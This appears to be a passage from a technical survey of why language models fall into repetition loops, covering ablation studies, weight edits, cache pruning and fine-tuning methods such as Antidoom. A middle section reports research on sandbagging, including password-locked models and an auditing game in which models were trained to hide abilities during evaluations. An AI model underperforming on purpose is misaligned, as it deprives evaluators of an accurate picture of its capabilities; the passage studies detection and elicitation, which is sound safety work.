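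In a study of loops, a probe might also memorise which prompts tend to cause them. De Negri and colleagues prevented this by keeping all ten responses to a prompt in the same part of the data. Their random alarms and text rules serve a similar purpose to control tasks by showing how much early warning is possible by chance or from the visible text. To rule out the effect of length, researchers could compare looping and healthy responses at the same position in the text.

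Even a probe that passes all these controls shows only that the information is present. To find out whether the model uses it, researchers have to change the activations or the components that produce them and see whether the output changes.

The objection matters less for the recognition condition in the Codex definition, which requires only that a model be able to tell what the user wants. Chen and colleagues were willing to assume that a little fine-tuning would bring out this ability, and training a linear probe is a smaller intervention. But the probe has to distinguish useful repetition from loops, and De Negri and colleagues did not test whether theirs could. A direct test would use pairs of outputs with the same repeated line, one from a request for a refrain and one from a request for a story. If a probe could distinguish the two using activations from the middle of the repetition,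 and could still do so on new requests, the model would have kept information about what the user wanted while it was looping.

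## Ablations and weight edits

Researchers mainly use two methods to test whether part of a network affects the output. In an ablation, they remove the part's contribution, usually by setting its output to zero. Some use the part's average output instead of zero, which disturbs the rest of the network less. In a weight edit, they change the stored weights, and the altered model then runs in ordinary software.

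Most of this work on loops targets attention heads and neurons. For each token, an attention head assigns weights to that token and the earlier ones, then passes on a weighted average of information from them. A neuron computes a number, its activation, from the current token's hidden state, then adds a fixed list of values, multiplied by that number, to the hidden state. Removing almost any part of a network may disturb a loop, so a good experiment also tests removing the same number of randomly chosen parts for comparison.

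### Induction heads

Suppose a text reads A B C D E A, where each letter stands for a token. An induction head gives most of its attention weight to B, the token that followed A the first time, and so makes B the likely next token. Once B is in the text, the head gives most of its attention weight to C. This works because a head in an earlier layer has added information about the previous token to each position, so the position of the first B contains the information that A came before it.

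*Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) scores heads by giving the model a sequence of N = 1,000 common tokens twice in a row. If a(i, j) is the weight that position i gives to position j, then

induction score = Σ a(i, i − N + 1) ÷ (N − 1)

where i runs from N + 1 to 2N − 1. In A B C D E A B C D E, N is 5 and the sum covers positions 6 to 9. It adds the weight that the second A gives to the first B, that the second B gives to the first C, and so on. If these four weights are 0.9, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.7, the score is 0.8.

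This kind of copying is useful when a name recurs in an article or a prompt contains examples to imitate, but it could also keep a loop going. After "the lamp turned the", an induction head makes "lamp" more likely, and each repetition adds another place where "lamp" follows "the". This would fit the self-reinforcement that Xu and colleagues measured in 2022, even in sentences made of random words.

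### Repetition neurons

Hiraoka and Inui (2024), in *Repetition Neurons*, looked for neurons that become more active when a model repeats itself. They collected 1,000 repetitive texts from each of four pretrained models with about 2 to 3 billion parameters. A text qualified if the same run of ten tokens occurred three times at equal intervals within 100 tokens. They placed the onset at the start of the second occurrence and gave each neuron the score

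Δ = (average activation in the 30 tokens after the onset) − (average activation in the 30 tokens before it)

Only a few neurons had very high scores, and the activation of the top ones kept rising as the repetition went on. Most were in the last layer, with a smaller cluster in the middle layers. Hiraoka and Inui suggest that the middle-layer neurons detect a repeating pattern and the last-layer neurons make the model continue it.

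One experiment tested whether these neurons cause repetition by setting their activations to zero from the onset of repetition in 100 new repetitive texts per model. This removed the repetition from up to 25% of the texts, or 35% with the best settings, a much larger effect than switching off random neurons. Perplexity changed little, so switching off the neurons did not ruin the text.

They also added 1 to the activations of repetition neurons while the models wrote texts that originally had no repetition. The more of these neurons they boosted, the more texts became repetitive. In one example about kitchen sink drains, the model finished its sentence and then began copying sentences from before the intervention. Boosting random neurons also caused many repetitions, though fewer, so a general disturbance can start a loop too. In *Understanding the Repeat Curse in Large Language Models from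 a Feature Perspective* (2025), switching on sparse-autoencoder features linked to repetition had the strongest effect in the smallest model, GPT2-small.

Hiraoka and Inui conclude that the neurons account for roughly 30% of the repetition problem. That figure is better read as the share of loops that this ablation stopped. Other neurons may take over for the ablated ones, in which case the figure understates the ablated neurons' role. The ablation also began at the second occurrence, so it tested what keeps repetition going rather than what produced the first repeat.

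### What the same parts do in ordinary use

Doan, Hiraoka and Inui (2025), in *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning*, measured what a model loses when these parts are missing. They gave Llama-3.1-8B ten labelled examples in the prompt and asked it to label a new one. In one task, sequences with a repeating pattern, such as "X H X H", had the label "Foo", and sequences without a pattern, such as "Z E W F", had the label "Bar". Because the labels were meaningless, the model had to learn the rule from the examples.

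They ablated either the 250 highest-scoring repetition neurons from the early, middle or late layers, or the 31 of the model's 1,024 attention heads that scored highest on a measure similar to the induction score. The table shows the change in the model's accuracy at labelling the patterned items, in percentage points.

| Pattern | Early neurons | Middle neurons | Late neurons | Induction heads |
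|---|---|---|---|---|
| X H X H | −0.7 | −3.8 | −43.4 | −76.7 |
| V D D D | −0.6 | −2.2 | −55.9 | −77.1 |
| X B V B X | +0.5 | −7.0 | −68.0 | −75.4 |
| Fruit, then animal | −1.0 | −1.5 | −38.0 | −53.1 |
| Vegetable, then vehicle | −1.7 | −5.2 | −59.3 | −63.2 |

Ablating the late neurons and the heads together lowered the result by more than 90 points on three of the five tasks, while ablating the same number of random neurons and heads had almost no effect. Ablating the induction heads also raised accuracy on the patternless items by 3 to 38 points, so part of the damage is a shift towards answering "Bar", the correct label for those items.

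Doan and colleagues infer that induction heads detect the pattern and then activate the repetition neurons, but the joint ablation result doesn't establish this. If the heads worked only through those neurons, removing all the neurons should do as much damage as removing both the heads and the neurons. The extra damage from removing both could mean that the heads and neurons work partly in parallel, or that each ablation left some of the chain intact.

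They then applied the ablations to 100 texts at the point where repetition began. Removing the induction heads or the late neurons made loops less common, by up to 40% for the late neurons. Removing the middle neurons also reduced loops and did little harm elsewhere. In translation into English, it changed the BLEU score (overlap with reference translations, from 0 to 100) by −0.8 to +0.2 points, while removing the late neurons lowered the score by 3.6 to 12.0 points.

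If an ablation stops a loop by damaging the model's ability to learn from examples, it is poor evidence that the model could have given a better answer. The middle-layer result is more useful because the model kept most of its abilities. It also suggests that the copying needed for loops only partly overlaps with the copying needed for learning from examples.

Similar loops may also have different mechanisms. In *Repetitions are not all alike* (2025), Mahaut and Franzon compared repetition that follows ordinary text with repetition triggered by examples in the prompt. They found several mechanisms, which may compete, overlap or replace one another, and attention heads contributed differently to the first repeats and to later cycles. According to the survey *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026), loops after ordinary text arise when attention collapses onto tokens that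 carry little information, such as line breaks, and involve no dedicated circuit. Ablating induction heads might not stop such a loop, so a failed ablation rules out only one mechanism.

### Why very long repetition can break down

Models can also fail to repeat a word indefinitely when asked, writing it many times and then switching to unrelated text. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) traced this to attention sinks, which are tokens, normally the first in the text, that receive far more attention than their content warrants. Sinks seem to help models write fluently by absorbing attention that isn't needed elsewhere.

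In Llama 2, the sink forms in two steps. Heads in the first layer attend mostly to tokens other than the current one. The first token has no earlier tokens to attend to, so all its attention goes to itself, which gives it a distinctive hidden state. A few neurons in an early layer respond to that state by adding very large values, which attract attention in later layers.

In the first layer, the latest token in a long run of identical tokens ends up in nearly the same state as a token standing alone. An attention head outputs a weighted average, and the average of identical values is the same value whatever the weights. The instructions before the run contribute different values, but their share shrinks as the run grows. If all tokens had equal weight, ten tokens of instructions would make up half of the average after ten repeats and 1% after 990. The same neurons therefore turn the repeats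 into sinks.

When Yona and colleagues set those neurons to zero, the large values shrank for both the first token and the repeats. Holding one neuron at its normal level on all later tokens stopped the switch to unrelated text in their examples and changed scores on five general tests by less than two points. The switch took from 450 repeats in a Llama 1 model to 4,000 in a Llama 3 model, and some words never triggered it. The switch is a robustness failure in a mechanism that works on ordinary text.

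### Removing repeats from the attention cache

Researchers can also intervene without changing the weights, by removing the repeated text from what the attention heads can use. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) tried this in *LoopGuard* after observing, as Duan and colleagues had, that attention in a loop settles on the repeated text. Their program checks for three signs: few distinct tokens, text that compresses easily and a streak of very confident predictions. If at least two appear and the repetition persists, it deletes the repeated part from the cache. It keeps the first 32 tokens, a thin sample of older text and some recent text without the repeats.

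LoopGuard was tested on two small models, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama3.2-1B, with prompts designed to cause loops. With the ordinary cache, between 93.5% and 100% of outputs looped, compared with 1.3% to 2.7% with LoopGuard. Pruning the cache whether or not the model was looping only lowered the rate to 79.8%. On a test that requires combining facts from several documents, the score was 53.6 with LoopGuard and 50.5 with the full cache.

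The loop figures include only repetitive outputs that ran nearly to their limit of 2,500 tokens, and the researchers did not check whether outputs that ended earlier were correct. One set of prompts tells the model to draft, correct and expand a text and then repeat the process, so the prompt requested some of the repetition.

Xu, Wu and colleagues also argue that reusing the cache stabilises loops, but an ordinary cache only saves computation, so reusing it shouldn't add repetition. Discarding parts of the cache can increase repetition. The H2O method, for example, keeps the tokens that receive the most attention, which in a loop are the repeated ones. On the prompts that request repeated drafting, H2O's loop rates were 99.8% and 100%, compared with 93.5% and 94.7% for the full cache.

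The number of interventions may be more useful for diagnosis than the loop rate. LoopGuard intervened 4.8 times per output on average, so the models usually began to repeat again after the first deletion. Copies already in the text help explain why a model stays in a loop, but something else made these models start looping again.

### Editing Gemma 4

Lazaridis and colleagues used weight edits to investigate the loops that Gemma 4 models produce in long factual lists. Their eight prompts asked for the episodes of *Firefly* and *The Wire*, the 88 constellations, the 151 original Pokémon, US presidents, EU member states, Marvel films and the noble gases. They ran each prompt using eight random seeds, both with and without written reasoning, for 128 outputs per model. All 51 loops across the four models occurred in responses to the prompts about the constellations and the two television series.

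The constellation list that ended in 41 copies of "Volans" shows how an earlier mistake can lead to a loop. The prompt asked for the names in alphabetical order. Entry 47 was Virgo, which is 86th in the full list, so the model had already skipped at least 39 names. Only Volans and Vulpecula come after Virgo, so unless the model went back or stopped early, it had two correct names left for the remaining 41 entries.

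To find parts to edit, the researchers took one looping output per model, zeroed the attention or neuron output of each layer in turn, and measured how much this changed the probability of the next token in the loop. In E2B, the smallest model, the loop repeated "Scorpius", and the model gave the word's first token, "Scor", a probability of 0.99997. Zeroing the neurons of layer 13 cut this to 0.017, zeroing the attention of layer 14 cut it to almost zero, and zeroing the neurons of layer 15 cut it to 0.002. Zeroing any other layer had little effect.

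They then ranked the neurons within a layer by

score = −Σ a(p) × g(p)

where a(p) is the neuron's activation at position p, and g(p) is the rate at which the log-probability of the loop token rises with that activation. The score estimates how the log-probability would change if the neuron were set to zero. With an activation of 2 and a rate of 0.3 at a single position, the score is −0.6. Removing the neuron should then multiply the token's probability by exp(−0.6), or about 0.55. A negative score therefore marks a neuron that supports the loop.

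The 26B model needed a different method because it is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small subnetworks, called experts. The researchers looked for experts that the router used much more often during a loop. The three they picked received under 6% of tokens before the loop and over 60% during it.

The researchers tried many edits, generated complete outputs with each, and kept the edits that removed the most loops with little loss on general tests. They then tested these edits, unchanged, on new random seeds and six other prompts, four of which were rewordings. For comparison, they made five random edits per model, each applying the same kind of change to the same number of parts in the same layers. The table gives the number of looping outputs before and after each edit, and the average number after the random edits.

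| Model | Chosen edit | 128 outputs used to choose it | 96 new outputs | New outputs, random edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E2B | One neuron multiplied by −0.8, another by 3 | 13 → 0 | 6 → 1 | 4.6 |
| E4B | Three neurons set to zero | 14 → 2 | 18 → 2 | 14.6 |
| 26B | Three of 3,840 experts switched off | 10 → 3 | 9 → 6 | 5.6 |
| 31B | 1,062 neurons set to zero | 14 → 1 | 13 → 3 | 8.6 |

Across the four models, loops in the new outputs fell from 46 to 12 out of 384 after the chosen edit. The random edits left about 33 on average, so some of the fall may come from disturbing the network at all, or from chance. The evidence that the chosen neurons matter is strongest for E4B, where the chosen edit left fewer loops than any of the five random edits, both with and without reasoning. For the 26B model, the random edits left slightly fewer loops on average than the chosen one.

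Outputs for the same prompt tend to succeed or fail together, so 384 outputs from six prompts carry less information than 384 independent outputs would. Lazaridis and colleagues allowed for this and estimated an overall fall of 8.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 1.8 to 18.0. The interval for each individual model included zero.

An even smaller edit, reversing the sign of one neuron in E2B, removed all 13 loops from the 128 outputs used to choose it. On the 96 new outputs, it only reduced loops from 6 to 4, removing five and causing three others. The number of outputs that ended on their own fell from 90 to 81. Trying enough edits on the same few prompts will turn up some that happen to work there, so edits need to be tested on new data.

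### Why the rankings changed

If a model had one loop circuit, the same neurons should rank highest across different loops. The researchers checked this with six looping outputs each from E4B and 31B. Between outputs for the same prompt, the lists of the top 100 neurons overlapped by about 10% in E4B and 21% in 31B. Chance would give about 1% or less, so the rankings contain some information, but far too little to identify a fixed set of neurons. The layer whose removal had the largest effect was never the layer they had chosen to edit.

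Part of the reason is that each ranking is specific to one repeated token. *Firefly* lists often ended up repeating the title "The Message", and lists for *The Wire* often repeated "The Detail". The neurons that support one title may not support the other. In the 31B model with reasoning, removing only the neurons that ranked high for both prompts left 9 to 11 loops out of 13. Removing 1,000 neurons from the *Firefly* ranking and 100 from the *The Wire* ranking left no loops.

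This can't explain why rankings also differed between outputs for the same prompt. Another likely reason is that many neurons can have the same effect, so small differences in the text can reorder the ranking. When the researchers set the three strongest neurons in layer 10 of E2B to zero, loops fell from 13 to 4, and the remaining outputs settled on various other constellations.

### Why the strongest signal was in the wrong place

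In E2B, layers 13 to 15 produced the repeated name, but the most effective edits were at layers 10 and 12. Removing neurons at layer 15 was worse than doing nothing, because the model settled on a different constellation. The researchers identified layer 10 by editing each layer from 8 to 20 and generating full outputs.

The layer ablation measured one prediction inside an established loop, when the next token was already almost certain. It showed where the network writes that token, but not what led the model into the loop hundreds of tokens earlier. Removing the key neuron in layer 10 changed the probability of "Scor" at the measured position by less than 0.0001. Lazaridis and colleagues suggest that the neuron's small effect adds up over the whole output. On this account, when the neuron is set to zero, other neurons can still lead the model to the same kind of list, while reversing the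 neuron's sign steers the model away from it.

The explanation is plausible, but the main evidence for it is that the edit succeeded, and reversing that neuron alone worked much less well on new outputs. Work by Hase and colleagues (2023), which the researchers cite, supports the general point. It found that the place where a model seems to store a fact is not always the best place to edit it.

### Loops that hide a knowledge gap

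If removing a few neurons stops the loop and the model then lists the constellations correctly, the missing names must already have been in the model, because the edit can't plausibly have supplied them. The edit then counts as elicitation under the Codex definition. If the list gets no better once the loop is gone, something besides repetition was wrong.

The edit mostly did not improve the lists. On lists with a fixed set of right answers, the share of those answers that the model listed rose from 88.2% to 89.3% in E4B and from 90.8% to 91.1% in 31B, and stayed near 99% in 26B. In E2B it fell from 79.5% to 69.5%, mainly because the edited model gave shorter lists of elements and Pokémon. A similar edit to another model, Qwen3.5-4B, removed the repetition from 111 of 181 looping outputs, but 54 of those 111 still ran to the length limit.

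Longer outputs show what replaced the loops. The researchers gave the edited models the same long-list test they had used for the repetition penalty. Without a penalty, E2B and E4B nearly always finished, but the two larger models did not.

| Model | Tight loop | Soft loop | Reached the limit without either | Ended on its own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31B, original | 24 | 2 | 6 | 16 |
| 31B, edited | 10 | 2 | 26 | 10 |
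| 26B, original | 17 | 0 | 17 | 14 |
| 26B, edited | 6 | 4 | 29 | 9 |

The edits removed more than half of the tight loops, but fewer outputs ended on their own. Most of the others became doom loops. The 31B model spent thousands of tokens trying to name the sixth episode of *The Wire*. It repeatedly proposed "The Detail", which is the title of the second episode, then rejected it and could not find another. The model seems to have been unable to recall the title, which probably caused both the tight loop and the endless correction.

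That reading does not fit the constellation lists. With the shorter limit, the original 31B model listed all 88 constellations in five of eight outputs, often checking its work letter by letter before answering. The edited model completed this check in only one of eight outputs and fell into doom loops in the other seven. The edit, not a lack of knowledge, stopped the model from finishing those lists. Before blaming a knowledge gap, researchers should therefore ask the unedited model for the missing facts one at a time, in separate conversations.

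Where the gap is real, it explains why the list is incomplete, but not why the model fails to stop. In one output, the 31B model wrote "I am looping" and carried on. This is some evidence for the recognition condition, since the model could describe the problem. When the researchers switched off the 26B model's experts that were active during long self-corrections, late tight loops disappeared, but new loops appeared in five of eight Pokémon lists. These experts apparently also help with ordinary checking.

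### Where a circuit came from

Finding the neurons that sustain a loop doesn't reveal which training stage produced them. All four Gemma 4 models were instruction-tuned, and Lazaridis and colleagues did not edit their base versions. The neurons may have supported loops since pretraining, or post-training may have given them that role. Hiraoka and Inui found repetition neurons in pretrained models, so such neurons can exist without post-training. The mechanism involving attention to line breaks also appears very early in training, according to *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models*.

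An ablation also does not show that a circuit is defective. Induction heads and late repetition neurons help models learn from examples, and the neurons behind attention sinks serve a useful function on the first token of every text. A loop may occur because other parts of the network fail to suppress a copying mechanism that works properly. Deleting the mechanism would stop the loop whether or not the mechanism itself was faulty.

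Checkpoints from each training stage would help show when the mechanism arose. Researchers could rank the neurons in each checkpoint separately, ablate the highest-ranked ones and compare the effect on loops with that of random ablations, using the same prompts throughout. If the base model already loops on these lists and ablating its neurons stops the loops, the mechanism dates from pretraining. If the loops and the effect of the ablation first appear after fine-tuning, that stage probably created the mechanism or gave an older one a new role. Because the rankings in Gemma 4 were unstable, researchers would need to capture more than one loop per checkpoint.

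## Light fine-tuning as a test of latent ability

Light fine-tuning is a short round of extra training on a few examples. Unlike an ablation, which may stop a loop by disabling something the model needs, it leaves every part of the network in place. If it removes a failure, the model probably had the ability already, because a few examples are unlikely to have taught it. For the same reason, the Codex definition allows a little fine-tuning as a way to show that an ability is latent.

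The argument fails if the fine-tuning examples supply what the model lacks. A few examples can't teach a model geometry, but a single sentence can teach it the title of a television episode. If a model loops because it can't recall a title that appears in the training examples, fine-tuning may stop the loop by teaching it the title.

### How little is little

No fixed number of examples separates bringing out an ability from teaching one. The score before training doesn't help either, because a model with a latent ability and a model without it can start equally low. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose measuring how much the model learns from the examples, in bits. The loss on an example is −log₂ of the probability that the model gives to the correct answer. For n examples, the excess description length is

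EDL = (sum of the losses, each taken just before the model first trains on that example) − n × (average loss on new examples after training)

Suppose two models answer yes-or-no questions at chance, which is a loss of 1 bit per question. Both train on ten examples and end with a loss of 0.1 bits on new questions. The first model's loss drops to 0.1 after one example, so its losses add up to 1.9 and its EDL is 1.9 − 10 × 0.1 = 0.9 bits. The second model's loss falls steadily from 1 to 0.1 over the ten examples, so its losses add up to 5.5 and its EDL is 4.5 bits. The two models have the same scores before and after training, but the first needed much less information to improve, which suggests it already had most of the ability.

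Fast early improvement during fine-tuning can also be misleading evidence of latent ability. Donoway and colleagues show that a model may improve quickly at first only because it has learned the format of the answers. They also show that a single example can sometimes teach a model a lot, because it can rule out many possible rules at once.

*Bits That Count* applies the measure to language models and reports that when a model already has the ability, a few bits in a single example can often bring out a large part of its best performance. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters can recover up to half of a pretrained model's performance gap.

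### Recovering abilities that are known to exist

Testing how reliably fine-tuning reveals a latent ability requires models that are known to have the ability. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, trained models to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. The good answers with the password showed that the models still had the ability, and the researchers then tried to recover it without the password.

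On tasks with long answers, such as programming and competition mathematics, one good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations were not much better than four. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test, recovery took a few hundred demonstrations. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that a whole written answer is harder to memorise and more informative than a multiple-choice label, which carries at most two bits when there are four options.

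Rapid recovery after a handful of examples points to an existing ability, but slow recovery does not show that the ability was missing, since the MMLU ability recovered slowly even though it was there all along. The speed of recovery also depends on when the model learned to hide the ability. In a small artificial task, models that had learned to hide it from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to recover it as models that learned to hide it later.

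Another control is to test the model on tasks that the examples did not cover. Greenblatt and colleagues found that demonstrations from one area of mathematics recovered performance in other areas just as well, and fine-tuning usually carried over even between abilities locked behind different passwords. A few algebra solutions can hardly teach a model geometry, so this is good evidence that the ability was already there. For mode collapse, one could train a model on varied names for bakeries and bookshops, then check whether its café names also become more varied, since training it on café names would supply the answers.

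Researchers should also train a copy of the model on the same amount of unrelated or unhelpful text, because training can change behaviour regardless of what the examples contain. Greenblatt and colleagues fine-tuned their locked models on the weak model's own poor answers, and scores still rose slightly on two of the four tasks. A small gain after training on good demonstrations may therefore not be due to their quality.

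### When recovery fails or overshoots

Fine-tuning recovers less ability when the demonstrations are poor. When Greenblatt and colleagues fine-tuned their locked models on answers from Llama 7B, a weaker model, the locked models did better than Llama 7B but often stayed far below their own performance with the password. On one task, explaining bugs in code, even good demonstrations did not fully restore performance, probably because the model could not imitate their style well. Recovery was always nearly complete when the demonstrations came from the strong model that the locked model had learned to imitate.

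Without demonstrations, researchers can try reinforcement learning, which works only if the model sometimes succeeds. In one method, the model wrote 640 answers in each of 50 rounds, and the researchers trained it on the best 64 from each round. This recovered most of the programming ability but worked badly on mathematics when the locked model imitated Pythia-1B, which almost never solves such problems. If a model succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, a round of 640 has about a 53% chance of containing no successes. Reinforcement learning would have the same difficulty with a model that loops on nearly every attempt.

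In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team trained models to hide abilities during evaluations, which researchers call sandbagging, and an opposing team tried to identify these models among harmless ones. Of the two models that sandbagged, Cedar hid its ability on many tests and Oak on only one, a set of computer-security challenges.

Prompting was unreliable, and Cedar gained less from new prompts than some of the harmless models did. But fine-tuning on one correct demonstration of a test fully recovered Cedar's and Oak's abilities on it. The team ran out of time during the contest, so it tried this on Oak's security test only afterwards. A model that does no better with any new prompt may therefore still have the ability.

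Training on demonstrations from one science question raised Cedar's score on the security challenges by 17 percentage points, but training on demonstrations from other tests did not improve Oak's score. Training the models to stop refusing harmful requests did not help either of them. Improvement on held-out tasks can therefore confirm that an ability exists, but a lack of improvement doesn't show that it is missing.

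Fine-tuning can also raise a score by more than the model was hiding. Oak gained 35 points on the security challenges, while the password raised its score by only 13. Harmless models sometimes gained 10 points on other tests. Some of these gains may come from real abilities that ordinary prompts don't bring out, but the team also picked the training checkpoint that scored highest on the test, which favours lucky results. A gain isn't evidence that the model was hiding anything, because the model may have been doing badly for another reason.

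At noughts and crosses, most models won nearly every game after a single demonstration. The opponent always made the same moves in response, so a model could win by copying the demonstrated game. A fair test of general skill would use an opponent that varies its play.

Success rates from these experiments probably overstate how well fine-tuning would work on natural failures. Both Greenblatt and colleagues and Taylor and colleagues warn that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that hide abilities for other reasons. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) describes a harder test that uses models trained to fail only on difficult cybersecurity problems and to resist some of the known elicitation methods. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) uses models whose activations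 change as well as their answers when the password is missing. It reports that prefilling, in which the researcher writes the first words of the model's response, partly recovers a hidden ability without training.

### How Antidoom trains a model to avoid loops

Liquid AI developed a form of light fine-tuning called Antidoom to remove tight loops. It first collects loops by having the model answer difficult prompts at low temperature. For each loop, it finds the first token of the first repeat, where the model could still have continued without repeating itself.

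Suppose a story contains the sentence "The lamp turned and the ship came no closer", and the model repeats it again and again. The second "The", which begins the first repeat, becomes the rejected token. Antidoom then finds other tokens to which the model assigned a high probability at that point, such as "Then", "Below" or "Nobody", removes unsuitable ones and keeps up to 20 as the chosen tokens. Each training example consists of the text before the repeat, the rejected token and the chosen tokens.

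In an early version of LFM2.5-2.6B, one of Liquid AI's own models, 11.4% of loops began with "the", 4.5% with "So" and 2.6% with "Wait". Antidoom limits how often these common tokens appear as the rejected token, because suppressing them too strongly would harm the model's reasoning.

The training method, Final Token Preference Optimization (FTPO), resembles DPO but changes the model's preference at only one token per example. It spreads probability over several chosen tokens so that one favourite doesn't replace another. It also works on logits instead of probabilities. The logits of the chosen and rejected tokens can move fairly freely, while a penalty keeps the others close to their original values.

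Liquid AI usually stops training when the chosen tokens beat the rejected one in about 35% of the examples. It reports that training to this point typically cuts loop rates from 20–30% to 1–2%, and that longer training tends to damage the model and create new loops. The rate fell from 10.2% to 1.4% in LFM2.5-2.6B, and from 22.9% to 1% under greedy decoding in Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model.

Both models' test scores also rose, with the largest gains at low temperatures, where loops had been most common. Liquid AI attributes all of LFM2.5-2.6B's improvement to the reduction in loops and argues that the training taught the model nothing new about mathematics or code. The training examples support this, because they contain no solutions and the chosen tokens come from the model itself. But Liquid AI does not report whether the gains came only from questions where the model had looped. If scores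 rose just as much on the other questions, the training must have changed something else as well.

### An independent test of Antidoom

Lazaridis and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B with the same procedure, using 10,777 examples, and tested it on 400 prompts that were not in the training data. They compared a run that stopped early with an otherwise identical run that trained on all the examples once, a full epoch. The table shows how many loops Liquid AI's detector and the researchers' own detector found, along with scores on some of the general tests.

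| Measure | Original model | Stopped early | Full epoch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loops in 400 outputs, Liquid AI's detector | 181 | 0 | 26 |
| Loops in 400 outputs, the researchers' detector | 74 | 0 | 23 |
| GSM8K (arithmetic) | 88.2% | 89.8% | 15.4% |
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 72.8% | 73.6% | 43.4% |
| WinoGrande (what a sentence refers to) | 80.4% | 83.8% | 31.0% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 27.7% | 28.1% | 25.7% |

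Early stopping removed every loop that either detector could find, and it didn't lower the scores. Training for the full epoch left some loops, created new ones and badly damaged six of the seven abilities tested. Guessing would score about 50% on WinoGrande's two-option questions, so a score of 31% suggests that the model often failed to give a usable answer. Researchers who tested only this version might have concluded that Qwen3.5-4B can't do school arithmetic, which the original model does well. A failure after fine-tuning is evidence of inability only if the training hasn't damaged the model, so researchers should test several checkpoints and include tasks that the model could do before fine-tuning.

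The same procedure did not help Gemma 4 E4B. It produced only 2,080 training pairs, and the model looped in 18 of 96 new outputs both before and after training, with four loops disappearing and four others appearing. Switching off three neurons had removed nearly all the loops on the same prompts, so the failed fine-tuning does not show that the model couldn't avoid them. Lazaridis and colleagues conclude that Antidoom's benefit depends on the model and on how many training pairs the procedure produces.

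### Outputs that stop looping but never finish

Of the 181 Qwen outputs that had looped, only 68 ended on their own after the early-stopped training. The other 113 still ran to the 4,000-token limit. Those 113 outputs show that the model could continue without exact repetition, but not that it could solve the problem or finish its answer. Some may have been making progress when they reached the limit, while others may have been in doom loops.

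The limit itself probably explains part of this. Of the 219 prompts that had not caused a loop in the original model, 98 (45%) also led to outputs that reached the limit after training, compared with 62% of the prompts that had caused loops. The gap could mean that the model was stuck on some of the latter prompts, or that they need longer answers.

Researchers could settle this by running the 113 prompts again with a much higher limit and checking the answers. Correct answers would show that the model had the ability but looping had kept it from answering. If the model kept going without reaching an answer, the loop may have been hiding a capability limit. The answers in the 68 finished outputs also need checking, because Lazaridis and colleagues recorded only that the outputs ended, not whether they were right.

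Even a correct answer would not show whether the model meets the recognition condition. Antidoom could teach a model to avoid repetition everywhere, including in a song that needs a refrain. Neither Liquid AI nor Lazaridis and colleagues report testing for this. Even if the trained model still wrote refrains on request, the training may have improved its ability to tell when to repeat.

### How much a failed recovery shows

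The value of a failed attempt depends on how often the method recovers an ability that exists. Let h be the probability, before the test, that the model has the ability, and s the probability that the method recovers it if so. If the method never creates an ability that was missing, then after a failure

probability that the model has the ability = h(1 − s) ÷ (h(1 − s) + 1 − h)

Suppose h, the probability before the test that the model has the ability, is 50%. If light fine-tuning recovers 95% of existing abilities, a failure lowers that probability to about 5%. If it recovers only 30%, a failure lowers the probability only to about 41%.

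In Taylor and colleagues' contest, training on one good demonstration of the same task recovered the hidden ability of both sandbagging models, so a failure under those conditions would be fairly strong evidence of inability. A failure after training on other tasks, poor demonstrations or too few examples is much weaker evidence. Two models are also far too few to estimate s precisely, and neither was hiding an ability to stop repeating itself.

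Researchers could estimate s for loops by making their own password-locked models. They would take prompts that a model normally completes, train copies of it to loop on those prompts unless the prompt contains a password, and then apply Antidoom without the password. If this restored complete, correct answers in most copies, Antidoom's failure on a naturally looping model would be much stronger evidence that the model lacks the ability to answer.

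## Repetition reported in deployed systems

Most of the experiments so far began with prompts that a researcher chose. Developers and users also come across repetition by accident while training or using commercial models. Only the developer can inspect the weights, training data and rewards of these models, and it sometimes publishes what it finds.

### Answer thrashing in Claude models

In February 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes switched back and forth between two answers to the same problem during training. Anthropic called this behaviour answer thrashing in the system card, a document about the model's abilities and risks.

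In the published example, the model has to find the area S of a triangle. It reaches the equation −S/2 = −12, which gives S = 24, but writes 48. It flags the mistake, works out 24 again and writes 48 again. Its output then includes complaints that it keeps writing 48 by accident, text in capital letters and a suggestion that a demon has possessed it. The episode resembles a doom loop, but it ends when the model multiplies both sides of the equation by −2, gets 24 and gives 48 as its final answer.

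Anthropic could look up how training had scored the answers to this problem. The label was wrong, so the model had received a higher reward for 48 than for the correct answer, 24. Anthropic often found thrashing on problems with wrong labels. An outsider with only the transcript could not have discovered the wrong label.

Anthropic also examined the model's activations. An attribution graph, which estimates how internal features contribute to an output, traced the 48 to a "say 48" feature that was already active during the problem statement. Given the activations for one token of the problem statement, an activation oracle (a language model that puts another model's activations into words) described a classic geometry problem with a standard answer of 48. Both results suggest that the model had memorised the wrong answer. A stronger test would be to switch off the "say 48" feature and see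 whether the model settles on 24.

Some sparse-autoencoder features related to emotion were also active. One feature for panic and anxiety was active during thrashing, but also during many long chains of thought that expressed no distress. Another, for frustration, was active when the model tried to evaluate an integral I and only arrived at I = I. These features may be active when the model is stuck, but they don't explain why it wrote 48.

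The triangle example fits the Codex definition of misalignment unusually well. The model wrote 24 several times, so it could produce the wanted answer, and it also wrote that 24 was correct. In Hägele and colleagues' terms, much of the error lay in the training objective, which rewarded something nobody wanted.

However, wrong labels did not explain every case. In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April 2026, Anthropic reported thrashing in more varied situations, such as over variable names in code. It now attributes the behaviour more broadly to memorised sequences. If a model keeps writing a familiar variable name instead of the one it needs, the reward may have been correct, and the problem may be closer to a robustness failure.

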